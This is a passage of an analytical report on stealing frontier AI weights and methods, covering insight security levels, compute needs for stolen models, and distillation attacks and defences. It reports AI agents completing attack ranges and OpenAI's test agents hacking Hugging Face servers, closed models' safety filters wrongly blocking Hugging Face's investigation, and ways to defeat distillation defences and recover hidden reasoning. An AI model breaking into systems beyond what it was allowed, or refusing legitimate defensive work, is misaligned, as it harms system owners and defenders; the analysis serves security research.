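Stolen know-how may stay useful for longer than stolen weights. The weights give a thief one working model immediately, but the original developer will soon replace it with a better one. A good training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Using it takes enough compute, data and skilled engineers, so a criminal group may get nothing from a method that would save a large company years of work. The company's advantage ends when competitors discover the same method or it becomes outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights stay valuable for years and others for only weeks.

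Methods are also harder to protect. A developer can keep weights on a few servers and prohibit copies on laptops, but it cannot do the same with the ideas its researchers need for their work, which are in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some of the most important ideas are also so short that a limit on outgoing data would not stop them from leaking. Participants in the study's workshop said that the central idea behind the transformer, the architecture of most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

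Twenty experts contributed to the workshop in May 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most came from the earlier work on weights, but six were specific to insights, including coaxing information out of staff in conversation, learning it from former employees and reading it over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human intelligence operations. They also judged several techniques feasible even for OC1, since careless configuration or an exposed password can let in an attacker with very little skill.

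The study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to defend against the same five classes of attacker. The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments so that no single person knows everything. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of sharing research only with teams that need it. By ISL4 the developer separates compartments with encryption, restricts foreign travel and requires staff to report certain relationships. At ISL5 it bans remote work on the protected insights, provides living quarters on site and prevents anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

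Few AI researchers would probably agree to live that way, and the restrictions would also slow research that depends on combining ideas from different areas. Developers may therefore protect their weights more strongly than their methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this reasonable if the weights are at greater risk. But better weight security might push a capable state towards stealing methods, and it would still want large numbers of chips to use them.

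### Break-ins run by AI

The prices so far are based on people doing most of the work. AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and carry out long tasks, may make that work cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tested them on a cyber range, a simulated company network that an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version of the model did so in 6 of 10.

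The rise from three completions to six may exaggerate the improvement. Two versions that each succeeded 45 per cent of the time would differ by at least three completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. It is more important that a model completed the full sequence at all, because an intruder has to use what it learns at one step to plan the next. Many earlier tests asked models to solve isolated puzzles.

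Cheap agents could reduce A in the cost formula. Suppose wages account for the whole $10 million of an OC4 operation, and agents can replace 90 of the 100 people at a tenth of the cost. The operation would then cost $1.9 million. With even odds of success, the price of the weights would fall from $20 million to $3.8 million, and the useful ceiling from $40 million to about $24 million. Agents could also make it affordable to attack many more targets, or to try many more ways into the same one.

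Less skilled attackers may also benefit. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports on an agent that criminals built to find and attack targets by itself. Researchers at the security company Symantec, who discovered it, said that its individual techniques were not new but that combining them lowered the skill needed for a broad campaign. Such attacks are far less ambitious than stealing a frontier developer's weights, but the agent could let a small group do work that previously required a larger and more experienced team.

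A range is still much easier to attack than a real developer. Its designers make sure there is a way through, and a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. In a real break-in, one suspicious action might alert the security team, which could then close the route and search for the intruder. Completing 6 out of 10 attempts on a range therefore doesn't imply a 60 per cent chance of stealing weights. Taking over a simulated company network also doesn't test whether a model can get through the extra layers of security around the weights, move terabytes out unnoticed, bribe an engineer or get into a guarded building.

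In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is better evidence of agents' ability to get past defences that people rely on than a simulation would be, but it does not show that they could steal closely guarded weights from a frontier developer.

Defenders can use the same tools. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in, safety restrictions on leading closed models misclassified some of the work as an attack and blocked it. The company therefore used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

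The argument is particularly strong for frontier developers. They have their best models before anyone else does and know their own systems, so they can search for flaws before attackers do. If they fix flaws as quickly as agents find them, theft might even become more expensive. But they have to fix every serious flaw, including those in their suppliers' software, while an attacker may need only a few. Better software also doesn't stop an attacker from bribing an engineer. Theft could therefore become either cheaper or more expensive.

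AI might also weaken the encryption that protects stored weights. Daily Sabah reports that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency said unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although the agency and other US officials said in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate and widespread. A thief could copy encrypted weights now and hope to decrypt them later, but the model might be out of date by then.

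Governed chips could be vulnerable too. An attacker who learned to forge the signatures on their licences could do as much as one who had stolen the regulator's signing key.

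## What compute an attacker still needs after stealing weights

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids paying for both the training run and the experiments that came before it, many of which failed. The experiments can cost more than the final run. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, developers use most of the compute they buy for experiments. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that can copy some ideas from richer rivals.

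The thief still needs compute to run the model, to adapt it and to build its successor. Stolen weights help least with the successor. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it, though a thief who reached the weights has probably taken some of the methods too. If the successor takes four times as much compute as the stolen model did, continuing from the stolen weights could save at most a quarter of that compute. The saving is usually smaller, because new models tend to have a different size or design.

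### Training and running DeepSeek-V3

Leading American developers rarely publish the size of their models, so the best public example is Chinese. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, or weights, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the weights are divided into groups called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of these groups, so processing a token uses only 37 billion parameters.

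The model's memory needs depend on all 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up 671 GB and fit in a server with eight 141 GB chips, such as Nvidia's H200, leaving 457 GB free. At two bytes each, they take up over 1.34 TB, as *FengHuang* (2025) calculates, and no longer fit in that server.

The compute depends mainly on the active parameters, N. For each token, the chip multiplies by each active weight and adds the result to a total, so inference takes about 2·N FLOP per token. Training must also work out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much again. Training on D tokens therefore takes about

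6·N·D = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) roughly confirms the estimate, reporting training compute of about 250 billion FLOP per token, against 222 billion under the rule. The rule omits the compute used to compare each token with earlier ones, which probably explains most of the difference.

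Dividing 6·N·D by 2·N gives 3·D, so the training run took as much compute as generating 44 trillion tokens. A single copy writing 50 tokens a second would need 28,000 years to generate that many, so an attacker who runs only one copy saves almost all the training compute.

Simple adaptation also takes little compute. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours in total, covering the main run, an extension to longer texts, and all the training that followed both, which took only 5,000. Memory is the harder requirement. During training, DeepSeek stored a more precise copy of each weight and the numbers used to adjust it, which together took 12 bytes per parameter. Adding the one-byte working copy brings the total to 8.7 terabytes, or eight H200 servers. A thief who trained only a small set of added weights would need much less memory.

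Long texts increase the memory needed for inference. For every token it has processed, a model stores some results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Zhao and colleagues put this at about 70 KB per token for V3, so a 128,000-token context, such as a long document or an agent's record of its work, takes 9 GB. The free memory in the H200 server could hold about 50 such contexts. V3's cache is unusually small. For a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that a single million-token context takes 328 GB, more than four H100s can hold.

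A FLOP count also leaves out how efficiently the chips work. DeepSeek's main training run took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That implies the chips ran at about a third of the H100's maximum speed. Inference is often much less efficient, because the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating.

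In reinforcement learning (RL), the model has to generate its attempts, at 2·N per token, and then train on them, at 6·N per token. V3 used little RL, but later reasoning models rely on it more, so 6·N·D understates the training compute a thief would avoid by stealing one of them. A thief who wanted to do more RL would need compute for both generation and training.

### From one server to thousands of agents

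A single user who accepts slow output needs even less than an H200 server. Zhao and colleagues report that the complete V3 model can run at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server that has a consumer graphics chip and costs about $10,000. At that speed, the server would produce about 1.7 million tokens a day, using the kind of chip that Aarne and Petrie's proposed rules would probably exempt.

Such a server is less useful for running models that reason at length. A 10-million-token task would occupy it for almost six days. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that terrorists who stole a model that was very expensive to run would find it hard to get much output from it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, similarly thinks that securing weights becomes somewhat less important if developers improve performance by using more inference each time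 they run a model. If they use the extra inference during training instead, its benefits end up in the weights, and a thief gets them without having to run that inference.

Running many agents takes far more chips, and the number depends on how fast each agent must work. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* measured a reasoning model of the same size as V3. When each user received 50 output tokens a second, each H200 handled 982 tokens a second, counting both input and output. The test had eight input tokens for every output token, so only about 109 of the 982 were output. One chip could therefore serve about two agents that wrote continuously, and a whole server about 17.

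DeepSeek's own service was slower for each user but much more efficient. According to figures reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the service generated 168 billion output tokens in one day in February 2025, using an average of 1,814 H800s. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, which implies about 51 simultaneous users per chip.

| Agents writing continuously | H200s at 50 tokens a second each | H800s at about 21 tokens a second each |
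|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 460 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 4,600 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 46,000 | 2,000 |

The figure of 20 chips is unrealistic, because DeepSeek achieved its efficiency by spreading the model over many chips. The smallest arrangement in its technical report uses 32 chips to read users' input and 320 to write the answers. The other figures in that column are probably too low for agents on long tasks. DeepSeek's users had an average of only about 5,000 tokens in memory, and DeepSeek had already stored the results for more than half of their input. If each of 10,000 agents kept 128,000 tokens in memory, those tokens alone would fill more than 1,100 chips with 80 GB of memory each.

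DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. The same number could run about 4,500 agents at the faster speed or 100,000 at the slower one, so an attacker who wanted to run that many would need as many chips as DeepSeek used for training. Compute use also adds up over time, and the fleet in Atlas Cloud's figures would use as many chip-hours in 64 days as V3's entire training run.

The 500 residual chips in the earlier comparison between theft and tampering would run about 1,100 fast agents, or perhaps 25,000 slow ones. Either number is plenty for a criminal group but far too few for mass surveillance.

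The type of chip also matters. With each user receiving 50 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis measured a total of 1,779 tokens a second per chip on Nvidia's newer B300s (*Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*), but only 74 on H100s (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*). Memory is one likely reason, since eight H100s hold 640 GB, slightly less than the weights need. The H100s reached 1,376 tokens a second when each user received tokens more slowly, so an attacker with older chips could still run many agents if it accepted slower answers.

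### How a stolen model loses its value

A stolen model is worth having only while it is better than the models anyone can download for free. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January, as measured by an index that combines many tests. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

Newer results on particular skills suggest a longer lead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for hacking and a September estimate of about seven months for a test on photos of furniture assembly. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in earlier internal tests. These figures measure different things, so they don't establish that the overall lag is growing. But the hacking gap matters more than the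 average to an attacker who wants a model for hacking, and theft may give that attacker two or three extra months.

Attackers can already get useful models for free. Epoch gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. An attacker who needs nothing more capable has no reason to pay for a theft. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, the previous version, was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so a more ambitious attacker might still want to steal one.

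The thief's lead also depends on when the theft happens. Suppose open-weight models catch up four months after a closed model's release, and a thief needs a month to get the stolen model running. The thief has a five-month lead if the theft happens two months before release, and none if it happens three months after. Banerjee expects unreleased models to be the more valuable targets, particularly if they speed up AI research.

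To always stay ahead of open-weight models, a thief would have to steal about three models a year if the lag were four months. At $20 million each, the price suggested by RAND's budgets for a developer at SL3, that would cost $60 million a year. With a seven-month lag, it would cost about $34 million a year. The price would probably rise after the first theft if the developer noticed it and improved its security.

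The hardware needed for a given ability also shrinks over time. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. An attacker who could wait that long might not need stolen weights or data-centre chips.

Getting a stolen model to run efficiently takes time. The thief may not have the developer's serving software, which divides the model among chips, batches requests and manages their memory. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how outside engineers, using 96 H100s, matched the performance of DeepSeek's own system. They published this more than four months after V3's release, even though the weights and a detailed description of the architecture were public. A delay that long could use up the thief's whole lead, though a less efficient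 system would work much sooner.

A stolen model is easier to run if its architecture is familiar. According to SemiAnalysis, two widely used serving programs supported DeepSeek's V4 Pro model on Nvidia chips as soon as it was released. A thief who stole a model with a similar design could adapt the same public code. With an unfamiliar design, the thief would have to write more of the software without the developer's help, and might need many more chips in the meantime. The thief also gets no updates, so the model's knowledge becomes dated and any faults remain until the thief fixes them.

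### When theft makes tampering more attractive

Stealing weights saves training compute but makes unlocked chips more valuable. Whether it increases or reduces an attacker's total demand for chips depends partly on what the attacker would have done otherwise.

Suppose the attacker would otherwise have trained a model like V3. Theft saves it 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 950 chips working continuously for the four months before open-weight models catch up. If the attacker uses 500 more chips for inference during those months because the stolen model is better, its total demand for chips still falls, but if it uses 2,000 more, its demand rises.

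The saving is much larger for a frontier model. Epoch speculatively estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 20 times as much as V3. At the same efficiency, stealing its weights would save the equivalent of 19,000 chips running for four months, and more if the attacker would otherwise have to repeat the experiments. Few attackers would add that many chips for inference.

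Many attackers could never have trained the model they stole and would otherwise have used an open-weight one. Theft saves these attackers no training compute, so any chips they add because the stolen model is better increase their demand for compute.

Running a stolen model also takes a different kind of cluster from training one. Training V3 required 2,048 chips with fast links between them, while separate eight-chip servers can each run a copy of the finished model. A mechanism that stops owners from linking large numbers of chips would therefore hinder training much more than the use of stolen weights, whereas a usage licence would affect both.

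Rental prices roughly indicate what unlocked chips are worth. SemiAnalysis puts the cheapest tier for an H200 at $1.22 an hour, or about $890 a month. At that price, 10,000 chips would earn their owner about $320 million over three years, before electricity and staff costs. An attacker who held that many governed chips without licences would have good reason to pay the $70 million break cost in the earlier example, even if they had only open-weight models to run.

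One theft changes this calculation very little. If the stolen model doubled the value of each chip's work for four months, the attacker would gain $36 million, or $16 million after paying $20 million for the weights. That advantage is gone in months, whereas unlocked chips can last for years.

Repeated theft has a much larger effect. An attacker who stole three models a year and kept the doubled value throughout would gain another $320 million over three years, for $180 million in theft costs. After theft costs, its chips would be worth about $460 million to it. A break cost just above $320 million would deter this attacker if it stole no models, but with repeated theft it would still tamper at that price. Raising the break cost further would remain useful until it reached $400 million, the price of 10,000 ungoverned chips.

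The assumed doubling is too generous for some attackers. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not profit by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with the original developer. The extra value would have to come from the attacker's own use of the model, such as for surveillance or military planning.

The doubling may be too low for AI research. Banerjee imagines thieves taking an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster, which could help a lagging country overtake the leaders. To benefit, the country would need chips to run thousands of copies of the model and the experiments they design. If most of its chips were locked, stealing the model would give it a much stronger reason to unlock them.

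## How distillation works and how providers obstruct it

An attacker who cannot reach a model's weights may still be able to copy some of its abilities through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Developers do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. An outsider can do it through an API, but gets much less information about the teacher.

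### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress a large model, or the averaged predictions of several, into one small enough to serve many users. They pointed out that the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers are also informative. A model that recognises a photo of a BMW assigns a small probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot", so the small model can learn something from these probabilities about which objects look alike.

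The model computes a score z_i for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose the scores for car, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.3, 0.7 and 0.005 per cent, so the two wrong answers have almost no influence on the student. At T = 5 the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The student trains at the higher temperature and uses T = 1 afterwards.

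Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Here the loss is a weighted average of two terms:

w·T²·(−Σ_i p_i·log q_i) + (1 − w)·(−log q_c)

In the first term, p_i and q_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, and the term is smallest when the two match. In the second, q_c is the student's probability for the correct answer at T = 1. A higher temperature weakens the first term's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about T², so the term is multiplied by T² to compensate. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the second term counted much less than the first.

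They tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74 errors, closing about 91 per cent of the gap between the two.

In another test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's general bias against answering "3" by changing a single number, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

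### What an API leaves out

A language model makes a similar choice each time it writes a token, often from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. To match the teacher, the student would minimise

−Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v)·log q_t(v)

Calculating this loss requires p_t(v), the teacher's probability for every possible token v at every position t. An API that returns only text reveals none of these probabilities, so an outsider cannot calculate it. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) also note in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that the two models may split text into tokens differently. Their probabilities then don't line up even if the attacker can see both.

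Some APIs return probabilities. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues write in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that this was common early on, but that many providers have since restricted it because the probabilities make models easier to copy.

The attacker can instead collect the teacher's answers and train the student to reproduce them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and its loss is simpler:

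−Σ_t log q_t(y_t)

Here y_t is the token the teacher wrote at position t. If the attacker could sample enough answers from the teacher's probabilities, this loss would average out to the previous one, so text alone carries the same information, but far less efficiently. If the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, one answer shows only one of the words. The attacker would need dozens of answers to estimate the proportions, and those answers would diverge after a few words.

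Another weakness of SFT is that the student trains only on continuing text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including mistakes it hasn't practiced recovering from. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, describe this mismatch as a reason to let the student learn from its own attempts as well.

### From prompts to a trained student

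In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) give a detailed public account of how to build a dataset for distillation. They ran more than 1,000 experiments. In most, they changed one step in building the dataset, trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the resulting 31,600 questions and answers, and measured the effect on tests of mathematics, programming and science.

Distillation starts with choosing prompts, and the choice matters a great deal. Among 27 sources of programming questions, the best produced average scores 17 points higher than the worst. Two good sources worked better than a mixture of 16. Choosing the questions that another model rated as hard, or answered at greatest length, added roughly another 4 to 6 points over choosing at random.

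The attacker then collects the teacher's answers. Guha and colleagues asked the teacher each question 16 times, because different solutions to the same question were about as useful as solutions to new questions. An attacker with a limited number of good questions can therefore build a much larger dataset.

They found that removing bad answers made little difference, although they had expected it to help. They generated 63,200 answers, tried various ways of selecting half of them, and found none that clearly beat using all of them. An incorrect solution may still contain enough correct steps to be useful, but the experiments don't establish this.

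Fine-tuning on the full dataset of 1.2 million examples raised the model's average score on 12 tests from 24 to 55 per cent, and its score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, from 8 to 53 per cent. But its score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge, fell from 12.7 to 10.2 per cent.

The final stage is RL, which Guha and colleagues left out. The student makes several attempts at each problem, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If one attempt out of four is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the average is 0.25, so the correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each of the others is 0.25 below. The grader can be very simple if the problem has a known answer or, for a program, tests to run.

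In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar process to agents. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 100,000 recorded tasks raised its average score on seven tests from 22.8 to 44.8 per cent. In a separate experiment, a smaller model trained with RL after fine-tuning scored higher on average than their best model of that size trained by fine-tuning alone.

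### What a teacher can do

Besides writing examples for the student to imitate, the teacher can create the tasks. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 ways of producing tasks, some written by people and others by models. On a 100-problem test of repairing real software, the student scored 32 per cent with the top-ranked source and zero with the bottom-ranked one. Two of the top four sources were synthetic repair tasks, and the other two were questions people had asked online, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need a frontier model for this step.

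The teacher can also grade the student's attempts during RL. This is useful for tasks like writing essays or giving advice, where no simple program can check the answer, but it takes many queries. If the student makes eight attempts at each of 100,000 prompts, the teacher has to grade 800,000 answers, and more if the student goes through the prompts again. Cui and colleagues note that this makes repeated grading expensive.

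In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models in this way. He argues that it would cost too much and that the grades from such models are messy, so the benefit would be modest. He thinks distillation matters mainly at the SFT stage, where it gives a model its first experience of a new kind of problem. A developer still has much work to do after that, including generating and filtering more data and running extensive RL. Lambert was replying to the analyst Ben Thompson, who had argued that distillation happens during RL and is becoming more important.

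Lambert's argument is plausible for developers that already have strong models and can run RL themselves. It is less relevant to a criminal group that wants only a competent assistant for one kind of task. For that group, the first stage may be enough.

### Reasoning traces and the best teacher

Many recent models write out a reasoning trace, the intermediate text in which they work through a problem, before giving a final answer. The final answer to a mathematics problem might be a single number, while the trace runs to thousands of tokens. A student trained on the trace gets examples of how to break the problem into steps, while one trained only on the number learns to answer immediately. Lambert considers data without the reasoning tokens very hard to train on.

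The strongest model isn't always the best source of traces. Guha and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba. R1 scored higher on several tests, including 23 per cent higher on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. Yet student models trained on QwQ's programming traces scored 1.9 points higher on average than those trained on R1's, and those trained on its mathematics traces scored 2.6 points higher. Raoof and colleagues also found that the best-performing model was not necessarily the best teacher for agent tasks.

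Nobody seems to have a settled explanation. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to work with. The student's limits could also matter. When Hinton and colleagues used a very small student, it learned best at moderate temperatures, where it could largely ignore some of the finer detail in the teacher's output. A small language model might similarly learn more from reasoning it can follow than from more sophisticated reasoning.

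This reduces the value of obstructing access to frontier models. QwQ and R1 are open-weight models that show their reasoning traces, so anyone can distil from them without a provider's permission. An attacker needs a closed model as teacher mainly in areas where closed models are well ahead of open ones. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American developers have a large lead.

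### From ChatGPT's style to worked solutions

In the best-known sceptical experiment, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT without knowing which was which. They judged roughly 70 per cent of the best imitation's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

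Tests of knowledge gave a very different picture. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where ChatGPT scored 31:

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations with ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The broad imitations learned ChatGPT's style, writing confident answers and using lists where ChatGPT did, but they got more facts wrong than before the training. Narrow imitation worked much better. Starting from ten examples, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 more questions with answers, and training on these closed almost two-thirds of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already knows, and that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

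The OpenThoughts results from 2025 are far more impressive, but they don't contradict this. Guha and colleagues started from a much better base model, chose subjects that depend more on method than on factual knowledge, and trained on 1.2 million long worked solutions. Their dataset is large but narrow, and narrow imitation had already worked in 2023. The fall in the specialist knowledge score also fits the earlier finding.

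Chi and colleagues (2025) changed the training method as well. They collected answers from GPT-5-Chat, a closed OpenAI model, to 200,000 prompts. Then they trained a second model, a critic D, to give the teacher's answer y a higher score than the student's answer ŷ. The critic's loss is

−log σ(D(y) − D(ŷ))

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The student uses the critic's score as its reward in RL, so it learns to write answers that the critic finds hard to tell from the teacher's. Because the critic does the grading, the attacker needs only one set of answers from the teacher and can keep reusing it.

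The critic and the student have to learn together. When Chi and colleagues froze the critic, the student began to exploit its weaknesses after about 300 training steps by writing excessively long answers, which the critic scored highly. When both kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged the answers. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 52.1 with the critic, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. Human judges also preferred the new method to SFT in most comparisons.

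This is good evidence that the method improves on SFT, but it does little to show that the student equalled GPT-5-Chat. The student was only 1.7 points behind before it learned anything from the teacher, so the test can't have measured most of the difference between the two models. The test used ordinary chat prompts, and the crowd workers in 2023 had already shown how easily a good style can hide weaker abilities.

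Cui and colleagues later found a flaw in the critic. Its loss rewards it for telling the teacher from the student, but RL depends on the differences between the student's own attempts. For about 15 per cent of prompts, the critic gave those attempts unusually similar scores, so small random errors could decide which one the student learned from. Their modified version reduced that share to below 2 per cent.

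### Checking accounts and watching traffic

The simplest obstacles control who may query the model and how often. Providers' terms of service forbid customers from using the model's answers to train competing models. A provider can also ask new customers for identity or payment details, limit each account's queries, and close accounts that break the rules.

Query limits on each account work only if an attacker cannot open many accounts. Suppose a provider allows 1,000 queries a day. One account would need more than three years to collect the 1.2 million answers in the OpenThoughts dataset, but 40 accounts could do it in a month. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to open, but they also exclude honest customers who lack the right documents. Low limits also inconvenience companies with large but legitimate jobs.

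To detect distillation in their traffic, providers look for accounts that work together, such as those that send similar prompts at similar times. They have to rely on such patterns because a single query reveals little about its purpose. A request to solve a mathematics problem looks the same whether it comes from a student doing homework or an attacker building a dataset.

This makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose 100 out of a million accounts are distilling, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest customers. The provider could investigate each case before closing the account, but that takes staff and gives the attackers more time.

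Watermarking can help a provider detect distillation after it has happened. The provider slightly changes how often its model chooses certain words, and later looks for the same pattern in the output of a suspected student model. A match might provide evidence for a lawsuit, but watermarking doesn't stop anyone from training the student, and it would hardly deter a criminal group that never shows its model to anyone.

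### Hiding the reasoning

According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer return their models' reasoning as readable text. Customers may get a summary instead. The model still reasons in full, so its answers need not get worse, but customers can no longer check the original reasoning for mistakes. In tests, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from all three companies' models.

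*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tried to measure how much hiding the reasoning helps. Jiang used Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, with 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. The simulated attacker asked each question once and trained on whatever answers came back. Jiang applied nine defences, one at a time, to the same set of answers, then tested both the student and the defended teacher.

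Removing the reasoning was the only defence that seriously weakened the student model. The student's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent, which Jiang describes as substantially worse than the same model before distillation. Its programming score did not fall, perhaps because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem.

Hiding the reasoning appeared to make the teacher much less accurate, as its own MATH-500 score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent. This is odd, because deleting the working from a finished solution should leave its final answer unchanged, so the procedure may have damaged many of the answers too. If so, the experiment exaggerates how much hiding the reasoning harms honest users. It may also exaggerate how well this protects against distillation, since the student would have been learning from wrong or missing answers.

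Even if a provider hid the teacher's reasoning perfectly, the attacker would still have the final answers. Jiang points out that the attacker could use these to train the student to produce its own reasoning. The student would attempt each problem and get a reward when its answer matched the teacher's, as in ordinary RL. This takes more computation and requires a student that can already solve some of the problems.

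### Altering the answers

A provider can also change the text its customers receive. Jiang tested rewording the answers, cutting them short, and replacing some of them with plausible wrong ones.

| Defence | Student on MATH-500 (%) | Fall in the teacher's MATH-500 score, relative to 78.4% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | none |
| Heaviest rewording | 69.4 | 8% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 24% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 13% |
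| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 4% |

None of these defences had a clear effect on the student's mathematics, since chance alone could produce differences of several points between students on 500 problems. Wrong answers did lower its conversation score from 8.2 to 7.6 out of 10. They would be unacceptable in a paid service, because nearly a third of customers' questions would get a deliberately false reply.

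These results may also underestimate the defences. Guha and colleagues measured 70.8 per cent on MATH-500 for the student's starting model without any distillation. Test procedures differ, but Jiang's undefended student may have learned little or no mathematics from the teacher, which would have left the defences little or nothing to prevent.

A more sophisticated method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the teacher chooses tokens. It uses a substitute student to estimate which tokens would make a model worse if it trained on them, and favours those tokens. In the original tests, it cut the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent when the teacher's fell by 20 per cent.

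Libon and colleagues argue that such a figure means little without a description of what the attacker can do. They separate the data budget D, the number of different prompts available, from the query budget Q, the total number of queries the attacker can send. The OpenThoughts dataset, with 16 answers to each prompt, corresponds to a D of roughly 75,000 and a Q of 1.2 million. The third part of their framework is the interface: what the API lets customers control and what it shows them.

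A repeat of the original test used the same models and 5,231 school-level mathematics problems. The original attacker had asked each question once and trained the student on every answer unchanged. Deleting obviously repetitive passages from the answers before training was enough alone to recover much of the student's lost accuracy, and it required no further queries.

Libon and colleagues then kept D fixed and raised Q in steps from 5,231 to four times that number. The attacker used the extra queries to ask again when an answer was wrong. At the three weakest of the defence's five strengths, making twice as many queries as there were prompts removed almost all of its effect. When the attacker could also choose how each answer began, larger query budgets removed almost all of the effect at all five strengths. Some APIs offer that option, though Anthropic has removed it from its recent models.

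A provider that makes its answers worse would find it hard to deny attackers these extra queries, because honest customers who get bad answers will also ask again. Libon and colleagues calculated how many queries an honest customer would need to get correct answers, and gave the attacker the same number. At the stronger settings, this was enough for an almost complete recovery.

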